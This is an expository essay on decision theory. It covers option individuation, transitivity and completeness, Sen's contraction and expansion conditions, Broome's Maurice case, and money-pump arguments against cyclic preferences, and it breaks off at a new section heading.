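# Can One Preference Ordering Govern an Agent's Choices? Transitivity, Time and Artificial Agents

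## Options, preferences and orderings

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, among the actions open to them. An agent in this sense is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. Most of the economists, philosophers, statisticians and psychologists who work on the subject start by assuming that an agent ranks the things it could do and does one that it ranks highest. The standard theory adds the much stronger claim that a rational agent has a single ranking of everything it might ever be able to do, and that this ranking governs each of its choices, whatever else is available and whenever the choice arises. The content of the ranking is almost entirely up to the agent. Hausman remarks in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that nothing in the theory makes it irrational for Peter to prefer a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots,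 unless he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

### What belongs on a menu

A decision problem starts with a menu, the list of options open to an agent on one occasion. If the agent does not know what its actions will lead to, the problem also includes the possible states of the world and the consequence of each option in each state. Bradley's *Decision Theory* uses the example of choosing between taking a bus and walking. The bus costs a ticket and arrives early in light traffic but late in heavy traffic, while walking is free and gets the traveller there a little late in either case. Most of the dispute about single orderings arises even for agents who know exactly what each option will bring, so uncertainty is a secondary concern here.

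McClennen (1990), in *The ordering principle*, states the usual conditions on a menu. Its options must be mutually exclusive, so that the agent can take at most one, and exhaustive, so that it must take at least one. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, explains exclusivity with a short dialogue. Bob says he is choosing between a morning lecture on Kant and an evening concert. Cynthia asks whether he has thought of doing both, so he has three alternatives: only the lecture, only the concert, or both. Bob can also stay at home, so exhaustiveness adds a fourth. If he would most like to stay at home, the first three alternatives leave out his best option.

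Overlapping options can produce contradictions. In 1968 the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued on this basis that utilitarianism, the view that an agent ought to do whatever brings about more good than any alternative, is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the argument with a teacher, Tom, for whom the best thing is to open the window and shut the door. If Tom ought to do both, he ought to do each. But then opening the window must bring about more good than shutting the door, and vice versa, which is impossible. Lars Bergström replied that Tom can do the two together, so neither is an alternative to the other. If Tom's options are instead the four combinations of window and door, one combination is best and the contradiction disappears.

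A menu can meet both conditions and still be impossible to rank. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, a character whom Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced in 1978 and Jackson and Pargetter (1986) took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. In Chung's (2019) version, from *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, the professor is invited to review a book and is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. The outcome of declining is between these two.

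"Accept" and "decline" are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but "accept" has no fixed rank because it includes two courses of action. It ranks above declining if Procrastinate goes on to write and below it if he does not. Splitting "accept" into full plans removes the difficulty. Accepting and writing then ranks first, declining second, and accepting without writing third. Hausman borrows from the economist Kenneth Arrow the general rule that an option's description must include "everything that matters to the agent".

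Jackson and Pargetter ask what Procrastinate morally ought to do. They defend actualism, which evaluates accepting by what he would in fact do afterwards, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists evaluate accepting by the best course of action that includes it, and conclude that he ought to accept. Both camps rank the three plans in the same order, but they disagree about which menu he faces when he answers the letter. In a passage quoted in a blog post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set to evaluate. They write that to learn what an agent ought to do at a given time, one should look at the most specific relevant actions possible at that time.

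This leaves them with two verdicts: Procrastinate should turn the invitation down, and he should also accept it and produce the review. They reply that he could still do everything he ought, because if he did say yes and write, it would be false that he would not have written, and he would no longer be obliged to say no. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on the same blog, supposes instead that he is only overwhelmingly likely to fail to write. Then even if he does write, failure was still overwhelmingly likely when he replied, so the reason for saying no stands and he cannot meet both obligations. The post concludes that reasons bear on single acts, and that "say yes and then write" is a sequence that nobody can perform in a single act. If that is right, an agent can rank a plan that it cannot choose now. Anyone who tests an agent's preferences for consistency therefore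 has to settle first what its options are. Otherwise, an inconsistency may come from how the tester listed the options.

### Ranking the options

Bob has four options: he can attend both events, only the concert, or only the lecture, or he can stay home. Strict preference, indifference and preferential gaps between options can all be defined using one relation, "ranks at least as high as". Bob strictly prefers one option to another if he ranks the first at least as high as the second, but doesn't rank the second at least as high as the first. He is indifferent between two options if he ranks each at least as high as the other. There is a preferential gap between them if he ranks neither at least as high as the other.

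Suppose Bob strictly prefers going to both the Brahms concert and the Kant lecture to every other option, and strictly prefers going to either one alone to staying at home. He may be indifferent between the concert alone and the lecture alone, or he may be unable to compare them, in which case he has a gap in his preferences. A small bonus can distinguish the two cases. A free drink in the interval would make him prefer the concert if he is indifferent, but it might not if he cannot compare the two events.

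Preferences are complete if no pair of options has a preferential gap. They are transitive if, whenever Bob ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, he ranks A at least as high as C. An ordering is a preference relation that is both complete and transitive. It allows ties, and other authors call it a weak ordering or a total preorder. If Bob ranks the concert and the lecture equally, he has an ordering, with attending both events at the top, attending either one alone tied below that, and staying home at the bottom. If there is instead a preferential gap between the concert and the lecture, his preferences are still transitive but not complete.

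Any ordering of finitely many options yields a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. One such function assigns each option the number of options ranked level with or below it, including itself.

| Option | Number if Bob is indifferent between concert and lecture | Number if he has a gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | 4 | 4 |
| Concert only | 3 | 2 |
| Lecture only | 3 | 2 |
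| Home | 1 | 1 |

The construction works for any finite ordering, and the proof uses both transitivity and completeness. If A ranks at least as high as B, then by transitivity A also ranks at least as high as everything that B does, so A's number is at least as large as B's. If A ranks strictly above B, A's number is larger, because A is included in its own count but not in B's. Completeness covers the remaining case, since if A does not rank at least as high as B, then B ranks strictly above A and has the larger number. The construction fails in the gap column because it gives concert and lecture the same number, although Bob does not rank them as equal. No other numbering would work either, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, on a finite set, a utility function of this kind exists exactly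 when preferences are complete and transitive.

The restriction to finite sets matters because some orderings over infinite sets have no utility function. Hausman describes Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, no utility function can represent her ordering. Each of the uncountably many levels of efficiency would need its own interval of positive length on the number line, but the line contains only countably many such intervals that don't overlap.

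Utility in this sense is a position in a ranking, not a quantity of pleasure. Only the order of the numbers matters, so their averages cannot be used to compare gambles. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure distances between options. If a traveller is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. This measure requires further conditions on how the agent ranks lotteries.

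### Menus without a best option

Elsewhere in Hansson's text, Bob prefers Mozart to Haydn, Haydn to Beethoven, and Beethoven to Mozart. If he is offered one record of the three, he has no best option, meaning one that he ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu, because for each record there is another he prefers. No utility function can represent his preferences either, since Mozart's number would have to be larger than itself. The same is true of any menu whose members form a cycle of strict preferences. Adding a Bach record that Bob prefers to all three would give the menu a best option, but the cycle among the original three would remain.

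However, an agent can choose from a single menu with much less than an ordering. If its strict preferences on a finite menu contain no cycle, at least one option is unbeaten, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other option to it. The agent can find one by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to an option it strictly prefers. Without a cycle, it never returns to an option it has left, so it eventually reaches one that is unbeaten. The agent also need not compare every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that a person who prefers A to B, C, D and E need not make up her mind about the other four. Nor does every violation of transitivity prevent a choice. An agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C, violates transitivity, yet it can choose A, which ranks at least as high as both of the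 others. So the need to choose something does not by itself justify full completeness and transitivity. The best-known argument for transitivity instead concerns money pumps, which are sequences of choices in which an agent's own preferences lead it to a sure loss.

### Preferences and choices

The account so far treats a preference as a judgement in the agent's mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead of by mental states, so that to prefer the concert is to pick it when the lecture is also available. On this reading completeness is automatic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out, because the agent inevitably does one thing or another. If Bob cannot compare the two events, he still ends up at one of them, and an observer sees the same choice that a preference would have produced. Completeness therefore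 loses most of its interest as a requirement of rationality.

People's choices can also differ from their preferences. On Hausman's account, preferences cause choices only in combination with beliefs, which may be wrong. Bob can prefer the concert but go to the lecture because he mistakenly thinks the concert has sold out. People also have preferences about matters they never get to choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Most philosophers and decision theorists therefore take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, though the choice-based definition still has defenders, at least for use in empirical economics. The distinction affects what counts as evidence of a transitivity violation. A circle in someone's judgements is a violation, but a circle in their choices might instead come from a false belief about the options, a tie that they broke differently each time,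 or a change of mind.

### Choices in sequence

Procrastinate answers the letter on one day and writes, or fails to write, on another. A decision tree shows the order of these choices. It has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, a branch for each option, and end points that represent complete courses of events. If chance affects what happens, the tree also has chance nodes. Procrastinate's tree has two decision nodes. At the first, he accepts or declines. Declining leads to an end point, and accepting leads to the second node, where he either writes or does not. The three end points represent his three full plans, numbered 3 (accept and write), 2 (decline) and 1 (accept and not write), with higher numbers for the plans he prefers.

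Backward induction solves a tree like this by settling the last choice first and working back. If Procrastinate will still choose by today's ordering after accepting, he will write, since 3 is more than 1. With the other branch removed, accepting leads only to an outcome worth 3, which is better than the 2 for declining, so he accepts. If he will instead prefer to put the work off after accepting, then accepting leads only to an outcome worth 1 by his present ordering, so he declines. In both cases the method gives "accept" the definite rank it lacked, provided Procrastinate correctly predicts his later choice.

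If the same ordering applies at every node of a finite tree without chance nodes, backward induction always reaches a top-ranked end point. Each node takes the highest number among its branches, so the starting node takes the highest number in the tree. If the ordering changes between nodes, the agent may not carry out the plan that looks best at the outset, as happens with the version of Procrastinate who stalls. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes this as a gap between planned and actual behaviour at later nodes. He avoids the gap by considering only actual behaviour and treating each node as the start of a new tree, which makes behaviour consistent over time by construction. This is a convenient way to set up a theory, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will do what it earlier intended.

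### From one menu to all of them

Completeness and transitivity are conditions on one relation over one set of options. For one ordering to govern all of an agent's choices, economists also assume, mostly implicitly as Hausman notes, that preferences stay stable over time and do not shift with the context or the other items on the menu. These further assumptions aren't needed for a single choice. An ordering of Bob's four options fixes which are best on each of the eleven possible menus of two or more, but tomorrow he faces only one of those menus. With twenty options there are over a million such menus. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* point out that the basic theorems linking choice to utility assume we observe choices from every non-empty subset of the options, which is practicable with four options but not with forty.

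An agent also never reaches many of the moments at which it might have chosen. If Procrastinate declines, he never reaches the desk where he would have stalled, although what he would have done there determined his reply. Real agents don't work through every node ahead of them either. Hammond observes that even the strongest chess programs can analyse in full only a small proportion of the possible continuations of a game. An agent faces one menu at a time, and most of the menus and moments that a single ordering covers never arrive. If its preferences are good enough to choose by whenever it does face a choice, why should they also have to agree with the preferences it would have had on all the other occasions?

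## Choices from different menus, and what counts as the same option

An ordering links an agent's choices from different menus. If Bob strictly prefers the concert to the lecture, he never chooses the lecture when the concert is available, whatever else is on offer. We can therefore set aside his mental states, list what he would choose from every menu, and ask whether a single ordering could have produced those choices. Two conditions, which the economist Amartya Sen named alpha and beta, are enough to answer that question.

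### Contraction and expansion

A choice function is a rule that picks out the options on each menu that the agent is willing to choose. Every menu has at least one such option, and if there are several, the agent would be content with any of them.

Contraction, or alpha, requires that an agent willing to choose an option from a menu still be willing to choose it when the menu shrinks, as long as the option remains. Removing options the agent would have passed over should make no difference. Expansion, or beta, requires that if an agent is willing to choose either of two options from a menu, then when the menu grows it must be willing to choose either one or neither of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates beta with a group who can walk to three restaurants and find no reason to pick one of the best two over the other. When they learn that they have a car and can reach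 two more restaurants, they may rule out one of the original pair only if they also rule out the other.

Each condition can fail while the other holds. In an example that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave in 1957, and that Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) discuss at length in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, a waiter offers a diner steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. The waiter then returns to say that frogs' legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner changes his order to steak. He chooses steak from the four dishes but not from the original two, which breaks alpha. His choices don't break beta because he is never equally content to order either of two dishes.

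Beta fails for Bob if he has a preferential gap between the concert and the lecture. Offered those two, he is willing to go to either. If a third option is added, the concert with a free drink, he rejects the plain concert because he strictly prefers the one with the drink. But the drink isn't enough to make him prefer the concert to the lecture, so he is still willing to go to the lecture. The new option has ruled out one of the original pair but not the other, which beta forbids. His choices do satisfy alpha, since an option that nothing beats on a large menu is also unbeaten on a smaller one.

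### The ordering theorem

An agent's choices from all finite menus fit one ordering exactly when they satisfy both alpha and beta. Choices fit an ordering when, on every menu, the agent is willing to choose all of the menu's top-ranked options and no others.

It is easy to show that choices that fit an ordering satisfy both alpha and beta. Alpha holds because an option that ranks at least as high as everything on a large menu also ranks at least as high as everything on any part of that menu. For beta, if A and B are both at the top of a small menu, they rank equally. If A is also at the top of a larger menu containing it, then by transitivity B ranks at least as high as everything there, so B is at the top too.

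For the other direction, suppose the choices satisfy alpha and beta, and build a ranking from the agent's choices between pairs. Let A rank at least as high as B if the agent is willing to choose A from the menu containing only A and B. This ranking is complete, because the agent is willing to choose at least one member of every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The agent is willing to choose at least one option from the menu of all three.

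- If it is willing to choose C, then by alpha it is willing to choose C from the pair B and C. It is willing to choose B from that pair as well, so by beta it is willing to choose B from all three.
- If it is willing to choose B from all three, the same reasoning applied to the pair A and B shows that it is willing to choose A from all three.

So the agent is willing to choose A from all three in every case. Alpha then implies that it is willing to choose A from the pair A and C, so A ranks at least as high as C.

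The last step is to check that this ordering reproduces the choices on every menu. If the agent is willing to choose A from a menu, then by alpha A ranks at least as high as every other option on it. Conversely, suppose A ranks at least as high as everything on a menu, and let B be an option the agent is willing to choose from that menu. By alpha, the agent is willing to choose B from the pair A and B. It is also willing to choose A from that pair, since A ranks at least as high as B, so by beta it is willing to choose A from the whole menu.

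The proof relies on choices from every pair and every triple. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* show that the result can fail if some of them are missing. Suppose that Bob, with his circular taste in Mozart, Haydn and Beethoven, only ever faces two of the records at a time. He satisfies alpha and beta, because none of these menus contains another and he is never willing to choose both records, but no ordering fits his choices. If a shop then offers him all three, he violates alpha whichever record he takes, because alpha requires him to take that record from both of the pairs that contain it, and he rejects it in one of them.

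When an observer has seen only some of the menus, the right test is the congruence axiom, which Marcel Richter proposed in 1966. It applies to chains of choices. For example, if the agent chose A when B was available, and B when C was available, it must never choose C and reject A. Bob's choices from the three pairs violate the axiom. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that congruence is necessary and sufficient for an ordering to fit the choices.

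### The polite guest

Sen's best-known counterexample to alpha is a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. He wants the apple but takes nothing, because taking the last one is rude. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. So he is willing to choose this apple when the options are this apple, that apple and nothing, but not when they are only this apple and nothing. By the theorem, no ordering of the three options fits his choices, though there is nothing foolish about them.

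Manners can also make choices cyclical. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a guest whose host offers two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that the diner who switched to steak is a different kind of case. He believes that only good restaurants serve frogs' legs and snails, and that a mediocre kitchen would ruin a steak, so the longer menu is evidence that the steak will be good. He cares about the steak's quality, which he could describe without mentioning any menu. In a similar case from Sen, a woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee, then goes home when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana,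 because she has learned what sort of person he is. In both cases the agent's beliefs change, but the ranking of final results can stay fixed. The diner, for example, can rank good steak above fish and fish above bad steak throughout. Alpha was never meant to hold across a change of belief, so such examples do little damage to the idea of a single ordering.

The guest's politeness is harder to accommodate because his rule cannot be stated without mentioning what else is in the basket. Luce and Raiffa also gave an example of this kind, in which an arbitrator divides a benefit between two people. In a version with simple numbers, each could get up to 10 units if the other got nothing, and the arbitrator awards them 5 each. It then turns out that the first person could never have got more than 5. The even split is still available, but it now gives him his maximum and leaves the other person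 5 short of hers. An arbitrator who thinks that both should give something up may move to 4 for him and 6 for her, which violates alpha for the sake of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds cases in which an option matters because the agent is free to turn it down. For example, going without food counts as fasting only if the person could have eaten.

### Splitting the options

One solution is to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" as different options. The guest then ranks taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. This ordering is consistent and fits all his choices. The solution follows Arrow's rule that a description must include everything that matters to the agent, but it means describing part of the apple's history as well as the state in which the guest ends up.

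Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn the repair into a general method. For each option, they ask whether choosing it from one menu differs from choosing it from another in any respect that the agent's standards refer to. If not, the two count as the same option. Taking an apple from a basket of two is then the same option as taking one from a basket of three, since neither empties the basket. Only taking the last apple has to be listed separately. Alpha and beta apply as before to the revised list.

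But the method needs some limit on what the agent's standards may refer to. Without one, every option could carry the name of the menu it came from. "Steak from the menu of steak and fish" and "steak from the menu of four dishes" would then be different options, and no option would appear on two menus. Consider an agent that picks dishes by rolling dice. If each option it picks is assigned 1 and each option it leaves is assigned 0, the picked option has the highest number on every menu, so the choices fit an ordering with two levels. The resulting utility function cannot be used to predict choices from menus the agent has not yet faced. Any agent would satisfy alpha, beta and transitivity trivially in this way, whatever it chose.

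Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, thinks the difficulty is unavoidable. He calls the assumption that preferences do not shift with context "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization". But if economists drop it and include the context in the description of each option, they risk making their conditions of rationality trivial, so they need a principle for deciding which differences make two options distinct.

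### Maurice

John Broome proposed such a principle and used it to attack a widely held view about reason and desire. His chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) starts from David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity. The standard theory is moderate, since it allows Peter's preference for mouse droppings as long as it fits with his other preferences.

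Broome's example is a tourist called Maurice. Given a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. Between Rome and mountaineering he goes to Rome, and between mountaineering and home he goes mountaineering. He seems to have cyclic preferences. Maurice replies that staying home is two different options, because it would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering but not if he could have gone to Rome. If we call these options home-not-mountains and home-not-Rome, he ranks home-not-Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third and home-not-mountains last, so his preferences are not cyclic.

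Broome's argument against the moderate Humean, which Mamou reconstructs in detail, runs as follows.

1. Rational preferences are transitive. The moderate Humean accepts this.
2. If agents may split options as finely as they like, every pattern of choice is compatible with transitive preferences.
3. Transitivity therefore restricts what people choose only if there is a rational limit on splitting, or a rational requirement to rank some of the split options level.
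4. Either of these amounts to declaring certain preferences irrational in themselves, namely preferences between options whose difference gives no good reason to prefer one of them.
5. A Humean cannot declare any preference irrational in itself.

So for a Humean, rationality permits any pattern of choice. Broome writes that the Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Splitting is limited by a principle of individuation, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains could not justify a preference between the two ways of staying home, then home is one option and Maurice's preferences are cyclic. The requirement of indifference gives the same result without merging the options. Maurice may list two ways of staying home, but he must rank them equally. He then violates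 transitivity, because he prefers home-not-Rome to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home-not-mountains.

The guest passes Broome's test easily, because taking the last apple deprives the other guests, which is a good reason to prefer taking one of two. A guest who took apples only from baskets with an odd number of pears would probably fail, since it is hard to see how the number of pears could justify that preference. Maurice's case depends on whether it is reasonable to mind seeming a coward to oneself or to others, and Broome does not rule that out. He objects to the idea that Maurice can defend his preferences just by saying that the two stays at home are different. As Hausman observes, applying the test requires a substantive theory of what it is rational to prefer, which the standard theory was supposed to do without.

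### Preferences that no menu can test

Maurice's defence has the odd consequence that he can never face a choice between home-not-Rome and home-not-mountains, because the first is available only when the menu is home and Rome, and the second only when it is home and mountaineering. Broome calls a preference practical if the agent could face a choice between the two options, and non-practical otherwise. Three of the six comparisons in Maurice's new ordering are non-practical.

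| Comparison | Could one menu offer both? | Which ranks higher for Maurice |
|---|---|---|
| Home-not-Rome and Rome | Yes | Home-not-Rome |
| Rome and mountaineering | Yes | Rome |
| Mountaineering and home-not-mountains | Yes | Mountaineering |
| Home-not-Rome and mountaineering | No | Home-not-Rome |
| Rome and home-not-mountains | No | Rome |
| Home-not-Rome and home-not-mountains | No | Home-not-Rome |

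A single ordering needs the lower half of the table because completeness requires a ranking of every pair, and here transitivity determines what that ranking must be. If Maurice ranks home-not-Rome above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he must rank home-not-Rome above mountaineering. Leaving that pair unranked would violate transitivity as well as completeness. The upper half alone is a chain of three preferences that no choice could close into a circle, so nothing Maurice does can show him to be intransitive. Broome therefore concludes that the moderate Humean's consistency conditions place no restriction on practical preferences. They can still restrict non-practical ones, but that is of little help to a theory of choice.

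In a 1996 paper that Mamou discusses, James Dreier proposed asking Maurice to imagine the impossible choice between home-not-Rome and mountaineering. If Maurice would rather stay home, his preferences form an ordering and his defence is sincere. If he had failed to notice that his preferences were circular, or noticed but did not care what he was turning down, they are irrational. A Humean can use this test to show that some people's preferences are intransitive without judging any single preference irrational.

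Mamou objects that a person can fail the test and still be reasonable. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But she feels homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home, so she chooses home over Rome. Asked to compare home-not-Rome with mountaineering, she picks mountaineering and fails the test. A third character, Alanis, is just like Mauricette except that she values being spared homesickness in Rome more than skiing. The test was meant to detect a special relation between home and the mountains, but Alanis passes it for an unrelated reason.

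These cases count against Dreier's choice of question more than against his idea. Mauricette needs to split Rome into two options. She ranks Rome without homesickness above the mountains, the mountains above home, and home above Rome with homesickness. This is an ordering, and asking her about the two versions of Rome would reveal it. Mamou anticipates this reply and says it makes the test far more demanding, because the agent must now check every comparison that might depend on the alternatives. He has a point, because if each of Maurice's three destinations is split according to what it was paired with, there are six options and fifteen comparisons, and only three of the fifteen could ever come up as a choice. It is hard to believe that Maurice must settle the other twelve before he can rationally book a holiday.

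Someone who defines preference by choice, as Samuelson proposed, has a more radical objection. On that definition Maurice has no non-practical preferences, so the lower half of the table records no facts. An experimenter could not create the missing menu either. A friend could let Maurice decide which of two invitations to receive, one to Rome and one to the mountains, knowing that he would decline either. But then both trips would have been available to him, and staying home would mean something different again.

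The usual answer is that people have preferences about many things they never get to choose, such as hurricanes. Researchers can ask about these preferences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, treat the answers either as reports of a state of mind or as further behaviour. Maurice can understand the question of whether he would rather have stayed home after turning down Rome or after turning down the mountains, and he can explain his answer. This seems enough to show that some non-practical preferences are real, but not that an agent has a full set of them. Nor will anything the agent does correct a mistaken answer. An agent that lacks some of these preferences can still choose well from each menu it meets, but there is no single ordering behind its choices unless a theorist fills in the missing preferences.

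### Consistency and purpose

Mamou's own solution is to reject the premise that any limit on splitting options condemns a preference. He argues that decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes whatever is relevant to the agent, and does not determine whether that description is right. A separate theory of how agents represent their options is needed for that. If Maurice cares about cowardice, the correct description counts staying home as two options. If he does not, staying home is one option and his preferences are cyclic. Philip Pettit had argued for something similar in 1991. People want things for their properties, so a trip to the cinema may appeal to John as an evening out and repel him as a disappointment to his mother, and decision theory depends on an outside account of which properties make two outcomes the same. This keeps transitivity from becoming empty,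 provided there is a fact about what Maurice cares about that does not simply follow from his choices.

Sen draws a more general conclusion from the same dependence. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he calls the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent purely among themselves "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. He opens a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, by answering yes.

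The reason is that two choices, unlike two statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. "The apple is ripe" and "the apple is not ripe" are contradictory whoever says them and whatever they want. Whether declining an apple from one basket conflicts with taking one from another depends on what the person was trying to do. Imagine a second guest who makes the same choices as the polite one but cares only about getting as much fruit as possible. Declining the last apple serves the polite guest's purpose but defeats the second guest's, so only the second guest has made a mistake, even though their choice functions are identical. Satisfying the conditions does not guarantee good sense either. An agent that always chose the option it ranked lowest would satisfy alpha and beta on every menu, because its choices would fit the reverse of its own ordering.

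Redescribing the options restores consistency in all of Sen's examples, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who worked out the most general form of redescription, deny that it answers him. Someone has to decide that the difference between one apple and two matters to the guest and that the number of pears does not, and the only way to decide is to look at the guest's motives. Redescription therefore uses the kind of information that Sen says is indispensable.

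The case for alpha and beta is therefore narrower than it first seemed. They are compelling for an agent whose aims don't concern the menu itself. If the second guest cares only about fruit and his beliefs stay the same, another apple in the basket gives him no reason to change his mind about the first. For an agent with manners, or a sense of fairness, the conditions hold only if the options are redescribed in a way that the agent's motives support.

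Economists once justified a single preference ordering on psychological grounds. William Stanley Jevons and other utilitarians of the late nineteenth century supposed that all desires reduce to a desire for one quantity, utility, which would make preferences complete and transitive. From the 1930s their successors tried to discard the psychology and keep the ordering, claiming that rationality alone requires it. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, argues that Hume's view of reason cannot support this claim. For Hume a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, so a critic of intransitive preferences would have to show that they involve inconsistent beliefs, and it is not clear that they do. An argument for a single ordering has to appeal to something the agent already wants, usually to avoid paying for a series of exchanges that leaves it where it started.

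## Cyclic preferences and the money-pump argument

The best-known series of this kind comes from a story that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955, which Gustafsson retells in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A university dean has three contracts for a candidate. A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate, who already holds A, prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 is enough to make up for the lower title.

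The dean offers her C in exchange for A and $20, and she accepts. He then offers her B for C and $20, and finally A for B and $20. She accepts these offers too, since she prefers the new contract each time. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can make the same offers again.

For this story to count against cyclic preferences, several premises must hold.

- Each of the candidate's preferences has some margin, so a small enough fee does not reverse it.
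- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and the trades she has already made do not affect them.
- She treats each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get.
- She knows from the start which offers the dean will make. Otherwise her loss might only mean that he knew more than she did.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

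It is odd to suppose that she knows all the offers but considers them one at a time. Most early criticism of the argument concerned this point.

### How foresight stops the pump

If the candidate knows the three offers, she can work out where each course of action ends.

| What she does | Contract she ends up with | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses C | A | $0 |
| Accepts C, refuses B | C | $20 |
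| Accepts C and B, refuses A | B | $40 |
| Accepts all three | A | $60 |

Suppose fees of this size don't change her preferences between contracts. She reasons by backward induction, starting with the last offer. If she held B, she would pay another $20 for A, so accepting B would leave her with A after paying $60 in total. She would rather have C and have paid only $20, so she would refuse B. Accepting C would therefore leave her with C, which she prefers to A even after paying $20. She makes that one trade and stops. The dean hasn't pumped her, because she prefers the contract she paid for to her old one.

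To escape, she has to predict what she will want at each later offer. Choosing a plan at the outset and starting to carry it out wouldn't be enough. Each of the four results is worse, in her view, than one of the others, so she needs some rule for choosing from a cycle. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes a result only if another one beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes A with $60 gone, because A for free beats it and also beats B, the only result it beats. The other three results remain permissible, so she may set out to get B. But once she has B, she can no longer have A for free, so she pays for the last trade despite her plan.

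### Offers that come back

In the 1990s both Edward McClennen and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that backward induction protects agents with cyclic preferences. But in 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against agents who use backward induction. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes this pump, in which the exploiter can repeat any offer that the agent refuses.

Suppose the dean announces that there will be exactly three rounds. In each round he offers C if the candidate holds A, B if she holds C, and A for a $20 fee if she holds B. Refusing an offer no longer ends the dealings. Let A-minus be contract A with the $20 fee paid, and suppose that she prefers it to B.

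In the last round she accepts whatever he offers. With two rounds left and C in hand, accepting B leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. With two rounds left and A in hand, accepting C leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she accepts. At the start, accepting therefore leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B. She prefers A-minus, so she makes all three trades and pays to end up with the contract she started with.

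This reasoning requires her to trust her own later choices even after she has acted irrationally. If she refuses the first offer, she has made a mistake by the standard of backward induction, and it isn't clear why she should then expect to choose rationally in later rounds. Rabinowicz thought that three rounds were too few for this to matter, since an agent firmly convinced of its own rationality could explain away an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that this reply does not cover agents whose conviction is weaker.

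Gustafsson explains how the candidate's doubts about her future rationality can stop the pump. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer she would blunder later and end up with C, but that if she refused it she would choose well and end up with B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses. Given these expectations, accepting would be irrational, so she predicts blunders only after an irrational choice. Her expectations are consistent, and a rational agent may doubt that she would choose well after choosing irrationally.

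Dougherty's own money pump does not rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade gives her a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other offers, so she has a reason to accept it without predicting anything. She finishes with the same three pints and less money.

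This version of the argument is narrower because it requires that the options come in units and that Jones's preferences between flavours not depend on how much ice cream she has. Her choices must also not influence one another, because if refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse every trade, she would do better to refuse the first.

### Paying at the start

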